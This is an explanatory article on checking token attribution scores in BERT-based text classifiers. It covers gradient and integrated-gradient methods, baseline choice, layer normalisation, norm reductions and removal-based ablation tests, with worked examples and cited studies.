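# Checking token attributions in text classifiers for special tokens, spurious words and frequency effects

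## Token attribution and what a sanity check tests

Token attribution is a way of explaining a text classifier's decision by giving each token in the input a number for how much it contributed. Tokens are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and a few markers that the software adds. Developers use the numbers mainly for debugging, to find out whether a classifier relies on sensible words or on accidents of its training data. Because the numbers can mislead, researchers have developed sanity checks, which are tests that a usable attribution should pass. Failing a check is evidence against an attribution, but passing doesn't prove it right.

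### From a sentence to a class score

For example, a classifier might label short texts such as "He likes playing" as positive or negative. This classifier is a fine-tuned version of BERT, meaning that BERT was trained further on labelled examples. Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced the BERT language model in *BERT* (2018).

BERT's tokeniser has a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces. Suppose it splits "playing" into "play" and "##ing", as in the BERT paper's illustration. The hash signs mark the continuation of a word. The tokeniser also adds the special tokens [CLS] at the start and [SEP] at the end. The three words "he likes playing" would then become six tokens: [CLS], he, likes, play, ##ing, [SEP].

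Each token then becomes a vector, its embedding, which is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token's identity, one for the sentence it belongs to and one for its position. In the smaller of the two original BERT models a vector has 768 numbers, so this sentence enters the network as 6 × 768 = 4,608 numbers. Twelve layers of self-attention follow, in which every position can draw on every other. At the end the classifier reads only one of the six resulting vectors, the one at [CLS], which Devlin and colleagues call C. It multiplies C by a matrix W with one row of weights per label, and softmax turns the resulting scores (logits) into probabilities:

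$$p = \text{softmax}(CW^{\top})$$

[CLS] and [SEP] have embeddings like any other token, so an attribution method will normally score them too. The input embedding of [CLS] is identical for every text because its identity, segment and position never change, so it carries no information about whether a sentence is positive or negative. The [CLS] position matters because information from the rest of the sentence reaches the output through it. *Learning to Explain* (2026) calls it a "natural aggregation point".

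### How the methods compute a score

Here, f(x) is the output being explained, such as the logit for "positive", $x_i$ is the embedding of token i, and $s_i$ is that token's attribution score.

The gradient of f with respect to $x_i$ is a list of 768 slopes, each giving the rate at which the output changes as one number in the embedding changes. The gradient norm is the length of that list:

$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert$$

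It measures sensitivity and has no sign, so it can't separate a token that supports "positive" from one that opposes it. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds up the products:

$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

In a linear model this is coefficient times value, the quantity that people have long inspected in regressions. BERT is far from linear, and a slope at one point can be close to zero even where the token mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. Their method needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for "no information", and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

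$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

Software approximates the integral with a sum, typically over 20 to 1,000 steps. Apart from numerical error, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. For text, the baseline may be a vector of zeros or the embedding of a mask, padding or unknown-word token.

The choice of baseline can substantially change the attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a mathematical survey of attribution methods, illustrates this with the function f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature ½. With baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Both results are valid, because each explains the change in f from its own baseline to (1, 1).

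Leave-one-out needs no gradients. It deletes token i, or puts a neutral token in its place, and records the change:

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

On the product function, with zero as the replacement, leave-one-out gives each feature a score of 1, because replacing either one makes the whole product zero. The scores total 2, although the output changes by only 1.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by averaging over every order in which the tokens could arrive. For a set N of n tokens, with v(S) as the output when only the tokens in S are present:

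$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

For the product function, the first feature added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each feature averages ½ over the two orderings. A 20-token sentence has 2²⁰ subsets, more than a million, so in practice people sample them. The analyst must also decide how to define v(S) when tokens are absent, and whether [CLS] and [SEP] can be removed.

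LIME (short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes random subsets of tokens, runs the classifier on each altered text, and fits a linear model to the results. With $z_i = 1$ when token i stays and 0 when it goes, LIME chooses weights that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(x_z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

usually with a penalty for complexity. Here π(z) gives more influence to texts closer to the original, and the score $s_i$ is the weight $w_i$. One particular choice of π, without the penalty, reproduces the Shapley values.

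Attention weights are the cheapest candidate, since the network computes them anyway. In each attention head a position takes a weighted average over all positions, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. A simple score averages the weight that the [CLS] position gives to token i over the 12 heads of a layer:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12} A^{(h)}_{\text{CLS},\,i}$$

More elaborate versions of attention-based attribution combine the weights of all layers. Sarpong and Commey summarise the objection that quite different attention patterns can produce nearly the same prediction, so the pattern doesn't show which tokens mattered. Wu and Ong (2021) report results consistent with this objection in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*. They fine-tuned BERT on four sentiment datasets and deleted words in descending order of score. Accuracy fell at similar rates with the different gradient-based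 scores, whereas scores traced through attention weights alone did little better than deleting words at random.

### Reducing 768 numbers to one

A gradient gives 768 numbers per token and a heatmap needs one. The usual reductions are the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), the mean, and the dot product with the embedding. They can reverse a ranking, as an invented example with two-number embeddings shows:

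| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, −4) | (2, 2) |
| Embedding | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| L1 norm of gradient | 7 | 4 |
| L2 norm of gradient | 5 | 2.8 |
| Mean of gradient | −0.5 | 2 |
| Dot product with embedding | 2 | 4 |

Token A wins under both norms and loses under the mean and the dot product, because its large slopes partly cancel.

The effect is just as visible in real models. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, fine-tuned two multilingual models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then correlated the attribution scores of English words with those of the matching words in Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French translations. For gradient times input, the correlation was 0.06 when they took the mean over embedding dimensions and 0.72 when they took the L2 norm. For integrated gradients,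 the same change raised it from 0.19 to 0.61.

That is a large gap for what looks like a formatting decision. The gap doesn't quite establish that the L2 norm is more faithful, since a method that gave high scores to personal names in every language, whatever the model did with them, would also do well on this test. The L2 norm also discards the signs that the completeness of integrated gradients depends on, so the token scores no longer add up to the change in output.

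"We used gradients" does not fully describe an attribution method, because gradient methods have many versions. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compared eight versions of integrated gradients and six of the plain gradient, which combined three reductions with a choice between logits and probabilities.

### Attribution mass

Questions about a kind of token, such as whether separators get too much credit, require adding scores up. The attribution mass of a set of tokens T is its share of the total absolute score:

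$$\text{mass}(T) = \frac{\sum_{i \in T} |s_i|}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} |s_j|}$$

Suppose the six tokens of "He likes playing" receive these scores: [CLS] +0.10, he −0.05, likes +0.50, play +0.10, ##ing −0.05, [SEP] −0.20. The absolute values sum to 1.00, and the two special tokens account for 30% of that total. Counting only positive scores lowers their share to 0.10 out of 0.70, or 14%. The signed scores of the special tokens sum to −0.10, a small net push towards "negative".

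All three figures are correct, but they describe different things. Absolute mass measures the total size of the effects at a token, whether they support or oppose the class. Signed sums measure net support for the class and can hide two large effects that cancel. Current work uses several of these conventions. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) divides absolute mass between a prompt and the text generated after it. One procedure in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets negative scores to zero and counts a source as influential when its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of sources. An even split is a useful first baseline here too. It would give two special tokens out of six 33% of the mass, so a share of 30% is unremarkable.

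Averages over a whole dataset need the same care. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, study BERT models that detect dementia from speech transcripts and report both the mean signed and the mean absolute score for each token type. They keep only types that occur at least ten times and in an average of at least five transcripts, because a rare token's average is based on too few cases.

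### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution is faithful if its scores reflect what the model used to produce its output. It is plausible if it matches what a person would pick out. For "He likes playing", nearly everyone would highlight "likes", so an attribution that does the same is plausible whether or not the classifier relied on that word.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Bastings and colleagues recall earlier findings about BERT classifiers trained on film reviews: when a review contained a pattern such as "3 out of 10", the classifiers largely ignored the rest of the text. For such a review, a faithful heatmap would highlight the rating. One that highlighted the angry adjectives instead would look convincing but be wrong. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) adds utility as a third quality,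 meaning whether the explanation helps someone reach a goal, and warns that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can give users unjustified confidence. For debugging, faithfulness has to come first, because a developer who favors plausibility will tend to choose the method that hides the bug.

### Three causes of a high score

Suppose the classifier labels "He likes playing" positive and "he" gets the highest score. There are three candidate causes:

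- (a) The model uses the token. Its presence really does move the output.
- (b) The training data contained a regularity and the model learned it. Perhaps most sentences that began with "he" happened to carry the label "positive".
- (c) The method or the tokeniser produced the score. The token may have an unusually long embedding, the baseline may suit it badly, or the tokeniser may have cut a word into pieces that share its credit oddly.

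Causes (a) and (b) overlap. A model that has learned an accidental regularity does use the token, so a faithful attribution should score it highly. A cue is spurious rather than useful if the link between token and label will not hold on new text. An attribution score contains no information about that, so checking it requires looking at the data.

When Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients, they wrote that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate artefacts of altering the data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. They turned to mathematical axioms instead. Axioms such as completeness constrain a method, but they don't determine which baseline to use and can't show whether a cue is spurious.

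A film review example from Bastings and colleagues illustrates cause (c). For one BERT model and one sentence, the token "eastwood" got the highest score from the gradient's L2 norm, the lowest from gradient times input and from LIME, and a middling one from integrated gradients. The weights and the text were the same each time, so the differences must come from the methods. This doesn't mean that three of the four are broken. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative about the model only when the methods share a baseline, a path and a definition of absence, and these four don't. Still, a developer can't use the four heatmaps to find out whether the classifier relies on actors' names.

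A heatmap often suggests (b) but can't show it. In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026), a sentiment model's scores on tweets concentrate on @mentions, numbers and informal abbreviations, which the paper treats as spurious. It may well be right, but the scores come from the last hidden layer, where each position already contains information from its neighbours, so a high score at an @mention may not reflect the @mention itself.

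The dementia study shows how such a reading can fail. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde examined a classifier that makes its prediction at a [MASK] position in a prompt. High scores fell on the vocabulary of the speaking task, discourse markers and transcription artefacts, as if the model were exploiting its corpus. But masking the top-scoring tokens changed the predicted probability of dementia only weakly or in the wrong direction. Either the high scores were on the wrong tokens, or the evidence was spread over so many tokens that losing a few made little difference. It's hard to conclude more from 48 test transcripts.

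### What each check can isolate

Each family of checks changes one thing and holds others fixed, and that determines which cause it bears on.

| Check | What changes | What it isolates | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with token frequency | Nothing in the model; the analyst compares a token type's mass with how often it occurs | Part of (c): scores that merely track how common or rare a token is | Rare tokens can also be truly informative |
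| Planted cue | The training data gain a token that fixes the label | (c): the model's use of the cue is known in advance, so a low score is the method's error | Cues of other kinds |
| Randomised weights | The network loses what it learned; text and method stay the same | (c): a pattern that survives can't come from learning | Whether the new and old scores are accurate |
| Randomised labels | The training labels lose their link to the text; token frequencies stay the same | (b): a pattern that survives doesn't depend on the real labels | Whether the real link is spurious |
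| Ablation | The token goes; the model stays the same | (a): whether the output depends on the token | Whether the altered text was too unnatural to judge by, and whether the cue is spurious |

Sarpong and Commey call the two randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. They are necessary because scores that stay much the same after the weights are replaced with random numbers don't explain what the model learned. They are not sufficient because each check rules out only one way a method can be wrong. For example, a program could feed the network's weights into a random-number generator and print the output as attribution scores. Randomising the weights would change every score, so the program would pass even though its scores explain nothing.

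Part of their answer is a ten-item reporting checklist. Their two worked examples cover a credit-risk model and an image classifier, but the checklist also adapts easily to text. The right-hand column below shows it filled in for integrated gradients on "He likes playing".

| Item | What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model, training context and output | Fine-tuned BERT; logit for "positive" |
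| R2 | Unit of explanation, grouping and display | Word pieces, "play" and "##ing" added together; signed scores; special tokens in the total |
| R3 | Baseline | [MASK] embedding at every position |
| R4 | Meaning of "absent" | A token's embedding gives way to its baseline |
| R5 | Path or sampling design | Straight line, 1,000 steps |
| R6 | Axioms that hold and fail | Completeness holds for the signed scores |
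| R7 | Approximation error, seeds and uncertainty | Gap between the summed scores and f(x) − f(x′); spread over five training runs |
| R8 | Sanity-check result | Rank correlation with scores after randomising the weights |
| R9 | A faithfulness metric and a stability metric | Fall in the logit after masking the top tokens; change in scores after a small change to the input |
| R10 | Known failure modes | The path crosses points that match no real token |

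The checklist is a proposal, not a community standard. R8 requires only one of the two randomisation checks, and no item sets a threshold for passing. The checklist is useful because it exposes choices that would otherwise look like findings. R3 is the clearest example for special tokens. If the analyst leaves [CLS] and [SEP] unchanged in the baseline, as many people would, then $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for both, and integrated gradients gives them a score of exactly zero regardless of how the model uses them. With a baseline of zeros or [MASK] embeddings, the same tokens in the same model can receive a large share of the attribution mass.

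## How gradient scores can mislead on text

Gradient methods can produce scores that depend more on the method's arithmetic than on the classifier. Leaving [CLS] unchanged in the baseline is one cause, but there are several others, and small calculations reveal most of them.

### Saturation

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with a function of one variable:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

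If a model's output equals x between 0 and 1 and stays at 1 for larger x, its slope at x = 2 is zero. The gradient norm and gradient times input therefore both give x a score of 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 avoids this error by averaging the slope along the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

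Repetition in a text can reduce gradient scores to zero even for words that support the label. Suppose a review contains two compliments, and either would be enough for a positive label. We can model this as f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are 1 when the compliments are present and 0 when they are deleted. At (1, 1), both gradients are zero. Both leave-one-out scores are also zero, because deleting one compliment leaves the output at 1. Integrated gradients gives each compliment ½.

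*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) states that, in general, a partial derivative can be zero even when a finite step in the same direction changes the output. It also states that integrated gradients can understate influence near sharp transitions, and layer normalisation creates a very sharp one.

### The choice of baseline

Text has no natural baseline like the black image for photographs. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four options for a classifier based on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT: the zero vector, the [MASK] embedding, the [PAD] (padding) embedding, and the average of all embeddings.

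A linear classifier shows how much the scores can depend on the baseline. In this example, each token adds a fixed amount to the output, 1 for "the" and 3 for "good". Integrated gradients gives each token that amount minus the amount the baseline vector would add. The baseline amounts below are invented.

| Baseline | Amount it adds | Score of "the" | Score of "good" | Share of absolute mass on "the" |
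|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0 | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| [PAD] | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 75% |
| [MASK] | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Average embedding | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 25% |

Every row uses the same classifier. In a linear model, the baseline subtracts the same amount from every token's score, so changing the baseline can't change the signed order of the tokens, but it can change their order by absolute size. With [PAD] as the baseline, "the" becomes the most important word.

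Sundararajan and colleagues defend the zero vector as a baseline by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero represents a complete lack of importance. They concede that it isn't a valid input. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports no discernible pattern in zero-baseline scores and speculates that the baseline is the cause. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects to using [PAD] as the baseline because its untrained embedding could happen to be close to that of a particular word. The average embedding has a related weakness because it may not be close to any token's embedding.

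The argument for using [MASK] as a baseline is that pretraining used it to stand in for missing words. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, measured the model's output on sequences consisting only of one baseline token. At 100 tokens the output was 0.07 for [MASK] and 1.12 for [PAD]. An output near zero is convenient because the scores then divide up f(x) itself rather than its difference from an arbitrary number. But at 10 tokens [MASK] gave 0.48, and at one token the outputs were almost equal (1.36 for [MASK] and 1.40 for [PAD]), so [MASK] was far from neutral on very short inputs. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest that training may have altered the [PAD] embedding, whereas Enguehard calls it untrained. Neither paper tests its explanation.

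[MASK] has limits even in BERT. Pretraining masked only about an eighth of the tokens in a text, so a text made entirely of masks is still unfamiliar to the model. Many newer models predict the next token and have no mask token at all. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that for those models, neither zero vectors nor padding tokens work as a learned state of "no information".

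### The path between embeddings

Even with a good baseline, integrated gradients evaluates the model at points that match no text. Normally, no word has an embedding halfway between those of [MASK] and "good", and the method moves every token in the sentence to such a halfway point at once. Training never constrained the model's behaviour at these points, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it handles sentences.

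Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, tried to keep the path near real words. Their method, DIG, picks a vocabulary word close to the current point as an anchor, adjusts the anchor so that every embedding dimension keeps moving steadily towards the baseline, and repeats from there. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, this cut the average distance from a path point to the nearest word from 0.344 to about 0.23 on SST2, a dataset of short film-review sentences.

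To compare methods, Sanyal and Ren masked the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and averaged the change in the log probability of the predicted class, where a more negative result is better. DIG beat ordinary integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Annotators also preferred its heatmaps, although that is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. The evidence that distance from real words affects the log-probability result was weak, with an average correlation of only 0.32. Individual correlations ranged from −0.68 to 1.00, and each seems to be based on three methods.

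Enguehard then repeated the comparison with both baselines. These are the changes in log probability for DistilBERT on SST2:

| Method | [PAD] baseline | [MASK] baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.95 | −1.96 |
| DIG | −1.22 | −1.69 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | −1.99 | −2.02 |

Changing the baseline helped ordinary integrated gradients far more than repairing the path did. With [MASK] as the baseline, ordinary integrated gradients beat DIG on this measure in all nine combinations. However, gradient times input uses no baseline, and its result for BERT also moved between the two sets of runs, from −0.454 to −0.263, so something else in the evaluation must have changed too. The advantage of [MASK] is probably still real, because a second measure, the fall in predicted probability after removing the top tokens, also improved for DistilBERT. Integrated gradients rose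 from 0.251 to 0.445 on it, while gradient times input stayed at 0.112.

The third row is Enguehard's own method, which moves one word at a time from [MASK] to its real embedding and holds the rest of the sentence fixed. Enguehard notes that completeness then holds separately for each word:

$$\sum_j \text{SIG}_{ij} = f(x) - f(x \text{ with token } i \text{ masked})$$

The right-hand side is the leave-one-out score with [MASK] as the replacement. An exact computation would therefore give leave-one-out scores, apart from a final rescaling, whatever the path. The strong results are then less surprising, because the evaluation also masks tokens. The method also looks slow by comparison. Enguehard reports about five days of computing for 2,000 long reviews with BERT, while leave-one-out needs just one extra run of the model per token and no gradients.

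Sinha Roy and Kundu proposed another repair, which spaces points evenly along the straight line and then moves each to a nearby word. On SST2 with DistilBERT, their result was −1.65, against −0.95 for integrated gradients. But the −0.95 matches the figure Sanyal and Ren obtained with [PAD], and the new method uses [MASK], so the comparison appears to change both the path and the baseline. Enguehard's plain straight line with [MASK] did better than either. The repaired scores also failed to sum as completeness requires. The median gap was about 25% for both models on SST2, and for DIG it reached 110% with BERT on long reviews. Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended a gap within 5%.

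A small gap isn't enough to make the scores trustworthy either. When Enguehard raised the number of steps for BERT from 50 to 250, the gap fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but the log-probability result changed little (−0.981 to −0.999). Adding steps makes the integral more accurate but doesn't change the questionable path it is computed along.

Other variants avoid relying on a single baseline or a straight-line path. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) mentions Expected Gradients, which averages over baselines drawn from the data, and Guided IG, which chooses path points where gradients are low.

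Results for integrated gradients on large language models conflict. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) finds that integrating from a zero baseline makes attributions worse, because much of the path runs through regions unlike any real input. *GrAInS* (2025) finds integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried, on both language models and vision-language models. The two papers used different tasks, so an analyst can't assume either result holds for a new classifier without testing it. The amount of computation needed has certainly grown. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) needed about 500 steps for three families of language model and 1,000 for a fourth.

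### Layer normalisation

In BERT, the first operation on a token's summed embedding (word plus segment plus position) is layer normalisation. It subtracts the mean of the token's 768 numbers and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\text{LN}(x_i) = \gamma \odot \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sqrt{v_i + \varepsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $v_i$ are the mean and variance of the numbers in $x_i$, γ and β are learned, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Normalization removes a vector's length and keeps only its direction, so (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22) before γ and β are applied.

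Now take $x_i$ to be the summed embedding just before this operation, and ignore ε for a moment. Multiplying $x_i$ by any positive number c leaves the output f unchanged. The derivative of f with respect to c is therefore zero, and at c = 1 that derivative is

$$x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f(x) = 0$$

The left-hand side is gradient times input. It vanishes for every token, however much the classifier relies on that token.

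Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, give the version with ε. They ask whether a layer conserves relevance, meaning that the scores of its inputs add up to the scores of its outputs. For layer normalisation without γ and β, they prove

$$\sum \mathcal{R}(\text{inputs}) = \frac{\varepsilon}{v + \varepsilon} \sum \mathcal{R}(\text{outputs})$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the gradient-times-input score of each number. BERT normalises each token separately, so the loss applies token by token. With the usual ε of 10⁻¹² and a variance of, say, 0.0025, the fraction that survives is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

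Integrated gradients from a zero baseline doesn't escape. Its path consists of the points αx, which are just shorter copies of the input, and normalisation turns nearly all of them into the same vectors. Almost the entire change from f(0) to f(x) happens where α is around √(ε/v), or 0.00002. With 1,000 evenly spaced steps the first sample is at α = 0.001, well past it. At the sampled points, the term that enters the sum is approximately

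$$x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f(\alpha x) \approx \alpha^{-3}\; x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f(x)$$

and averaging over m steps gives

$$s_i^{\text{IG}} \approx m^2 \Big(\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{1}{k^3}\Big)\, s_i^{\text{GI}} \approx 1.2\, m^2\, s_i^{\text{GI}}$$

where GI stands for gradient times input. The multiplier is the same for every token, so integrated gradients ranks the tokens just as gradient times input does. For 1,000 steps it is about 1.2 million, which still recovers only 0.05% of the score on the far side of the normalisation.

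This ranking result comes from a derivation, not a measurement. *LibraGrad* (2024), a paper on vision models, proves the closest published result, which is that zero-baseline integrated gradients across layer normalisation approach zero as ε shrinks if the number of steps is fixed. The exact integral would behave differently, because it includes the jump near α = 0. Computers usually work with about seven significant digits here, so rounding error can be larger than gradient-times-input scores this small and change their computed order. A completeness check catches the problem, because the scores sum to almost zero while f(x) − f(0) is not close to zero.

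Everything depends on where the analyst takes the gradient:

- At the summed embedding before normalisation, the collapse occurs as described.
- At the word embedding alone, before the software adds position and segment, a token's score can be large. But the three parts must still total zero, so the word's score is exactly the negative of what its position and segment receive.
- After the first normalisation, this particular collapse doesn't occur.

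A [MASK] baseline also avoids this problem, because the path then changes a vector's direction as well as its length. Later normalisation layers act on sums of several signals, so they force the total attribution to zero but not each token's share.

Ali and colleagues propose treating the divisor in each normalisation layer as a constant when computing gradients, and doing the same with attention weights, which also break conservation. In code, this means "detaching" those terms before running ordinary gradient times input. To test the change, they started from a sentence of unknown-word tokens, restored the real tokens in order of score and recorded the probability of the correct class. The average on SST2 was 0.847 for plain gradient times input, 0.855 after fixing attention only, 0.907 after fixing normalisation only and 0.908 after both, so nearly all of the gain came from normalisation.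 A random order averaged 0.664, which shows that the plain scores were already quite informative in their set-up.

The repair belongs to the layer-wise relevance propagation family. Sundararajan and colleagues object to this family because two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores if their internal structure differs. Detaching a term is open to the same objection. On the evidence so far, the repair is still worth using for text classifiers, provided the analyst reports it.

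### Embedding length as a multiplier

Gradient times input has a geometric form:

$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f \rVert \, \lVert x_i \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the gradient and the embedding. If two tokens have the same gradient (1, 1) and embeddings (1, 1) and (3, 3), they score 2 and 6. In a linear model that is correct, because the longer vector really does add three times as much. In a deep network the local slope may not hold over the whole length of the vector, and the multiplier inflates the score anyway. Since embedding length can vary with how common a token is, this is one route to a frequency confound.

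Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the input by their difference, $x_i - x'_i$. With [MASK] as the baseline, a token whose embedding is close to that of [MASK] gets a small score unless the gradients are large.

Dropping the multiplier doesn't always remove the effect of embedding length. Doubling a vector just before layer normalisation leaves the output unchanged but halves the vector's gradient, so the plain gradient norm gives longer embeddings lower scores. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues recommend computing scores with and without the multiplier and comparing them (*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, 2021). The multiplier affected their image maps much more visibly than their BERT scores, where they believe its effect largely cancels in the sum over embedding dimensions.

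### Signs, norms and cancellation

Summing the products of gradient and embedding can hide a token, because positive and negative products cancel. If the 768 products for token A are all 0.01 in size with random signs, they sum to about ±0.28. If those for token B are all +0.001, they sum to 0.77. The sum therefore ranks B first, even though the L1 and L2 norms of A's products are ten times as large as B's. The mean is the sum divided by 768, so for a single model it gives the same ranking.

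The sum and the norm measure different things, and neither is simply wrong. The sum estimates how the classifier's output would change if the token's whole vector shrank towards zero. For token A, the effects of shrinking each component would mostly cancel out, but they might not if the vector moved towards a different word. The norm reflects that possibility, but it also includes slopes in directions that no real substitution would follow.

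Norms also discard signs, which a developer needs to tell which words pushed a text towards the wrong label. Wu and Ong used L2 norms, and the five words with the highest average gradient scores in one of their film-review datasets were "mess", "disturbing", "slick", "fine" and "laugh", a mixture of complaint and praise. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, chose a signed dot product because norms lose the signs, though they took absolute values when ranking the most influential tokens.

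### Logits or probabilities

The output f can be a class's logit or its probability. The eight versions of integrated gradients that Bastings and colleagues compared combine this choice with two baselines (zero or [MASK]) and two step counts (100 or 1,000), and their planted-cue tests measure how precise each version is. For two classes with logits $z_1$ and $z_2$, the gradients are related by

$$\nabla p_1 = p_1(1 - p_1)\,(\nabla z_1 - \nabla z_2)$$

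The first factor again reflects saturation. It equals 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and 0.001 when $p_1$ is 0.999, so a confident prediction has gradients 250 times smaller for the same change in logits. Within one text, this shrinks every plain gradient by the same proportion. But if raw scores are averaged over a dataset, texts on which the classifier is undecided will dominate unless the analyst first divides each text's scores by their total. Saturation affects integrated gradients more, because the factor varies along the path and gives the most weight to the stretch where the classifier is undecided.

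The second factor can change the ranking of tokens within a single text. Suppose one token raises both logits with a slope of 3, and another raises the first logit with a slope of 1 and lowers the second equally. The first token affects the logit $z_1$ three times as much as the other token does, but it doesn't affect the probability because it raises both logits by the same amount. Explaining the difference $z_1 - z_2$ avoids both problems, and Ali and colleagues do this when they look for gender bias in a sentiment classifier.

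Even with all these settings fixed, an adversary can change the scores almost arbitrarily by altering inputs or models while barely changing the predictions, as Sarpong and Commey point out.

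## Perturbation scores and ablation tests

An analyst can compute attributions without gradients by removing tokens and rerunning the classifier. Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values all work this way. Researchers also use ablation to judge attributions, removing the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how much the prediction changes. Both the scores and the tests depend on how the classifier handles text with tokens removed, which its training may never have covered.

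### Ways to remove a token

An analyst can remove "likes" from "He likes playing" by deleting it, which leaves "He playing", or by replacing it with [UNK] (the unknown-word token) or [MASK]. A language model can also fill the gap with words such as "loves", "hates" and "was". The analyst then averages the classifier's outputs for these words, weighting each output by the probability the language model gives the word. Deletion shifts the position of every later token. [UNK] and [MASK] preserve the length, but the classifier's fine-tuning data may have contained neither.

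Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write removal as an average over replacement values:

$$f(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[f(x_S, x_{\bar S})\big]$$

S is the set of tokens kept, $\bar S$ is the set removed, and q is the distribution that supplies the replacements. With [MASK], q always gives the same value, while with a language model it depends on the remaining words. Lin and colleagues prove that if two classifiers agree on every realistic text, ideal context-dependent replacement guarantees them the same scores, but a fixed replacement doesn't, because the classifiers may disagree on the damaged texts. Earlier work exploited such disagreement to build models whose reliance on sensitive features was hidden from LIME and from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values.

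Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing tokens. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two datasets, SST2 and SNLI. The SNLI task is to predict whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). They then removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of tokens with each method, so any difference in accuracy between methods had to come from the method itself.

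Replacing the token with [MASK] and using an attention mask to stop other positions from attending to it worked best. On SST2, zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than [MASK] did, and deletion lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.7 points more than the attention mask did. Using a language model to fill in a new token was often more than 10 points worse than the best method.

Hase and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign of less familiar text, but this is doubtful when a language model refills the removed words. If it replaces "likes" with "hates", the sentence is still natural and the classifier's prediction should change. Replacing "likes" with [MASK] doesn't add false evidence of this kind.

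### Redundant cues

As with the two compliments in the saturation example, leave-one-out can give zero to cues that decide the label. When either of two cues is enough, the output is f = max(a, b), where a and b are 1 when the cues are present and 0 when they are absent. With both present, the leave-one-out scores are

$$s_a = \max(1,1) - \max(0,1) = 0, \qquad s_b = \max(1,1) - \max(1,0) = 0$$

Shapley values give each cue 0.5, because whichever cue arrives first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing.

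The zeros are correct in that removing either cue alone doesn't change the output. But a developer would be wrong to conclude that the classifier ignores these words, because removing both cues together lowers the output from 1 to 0.

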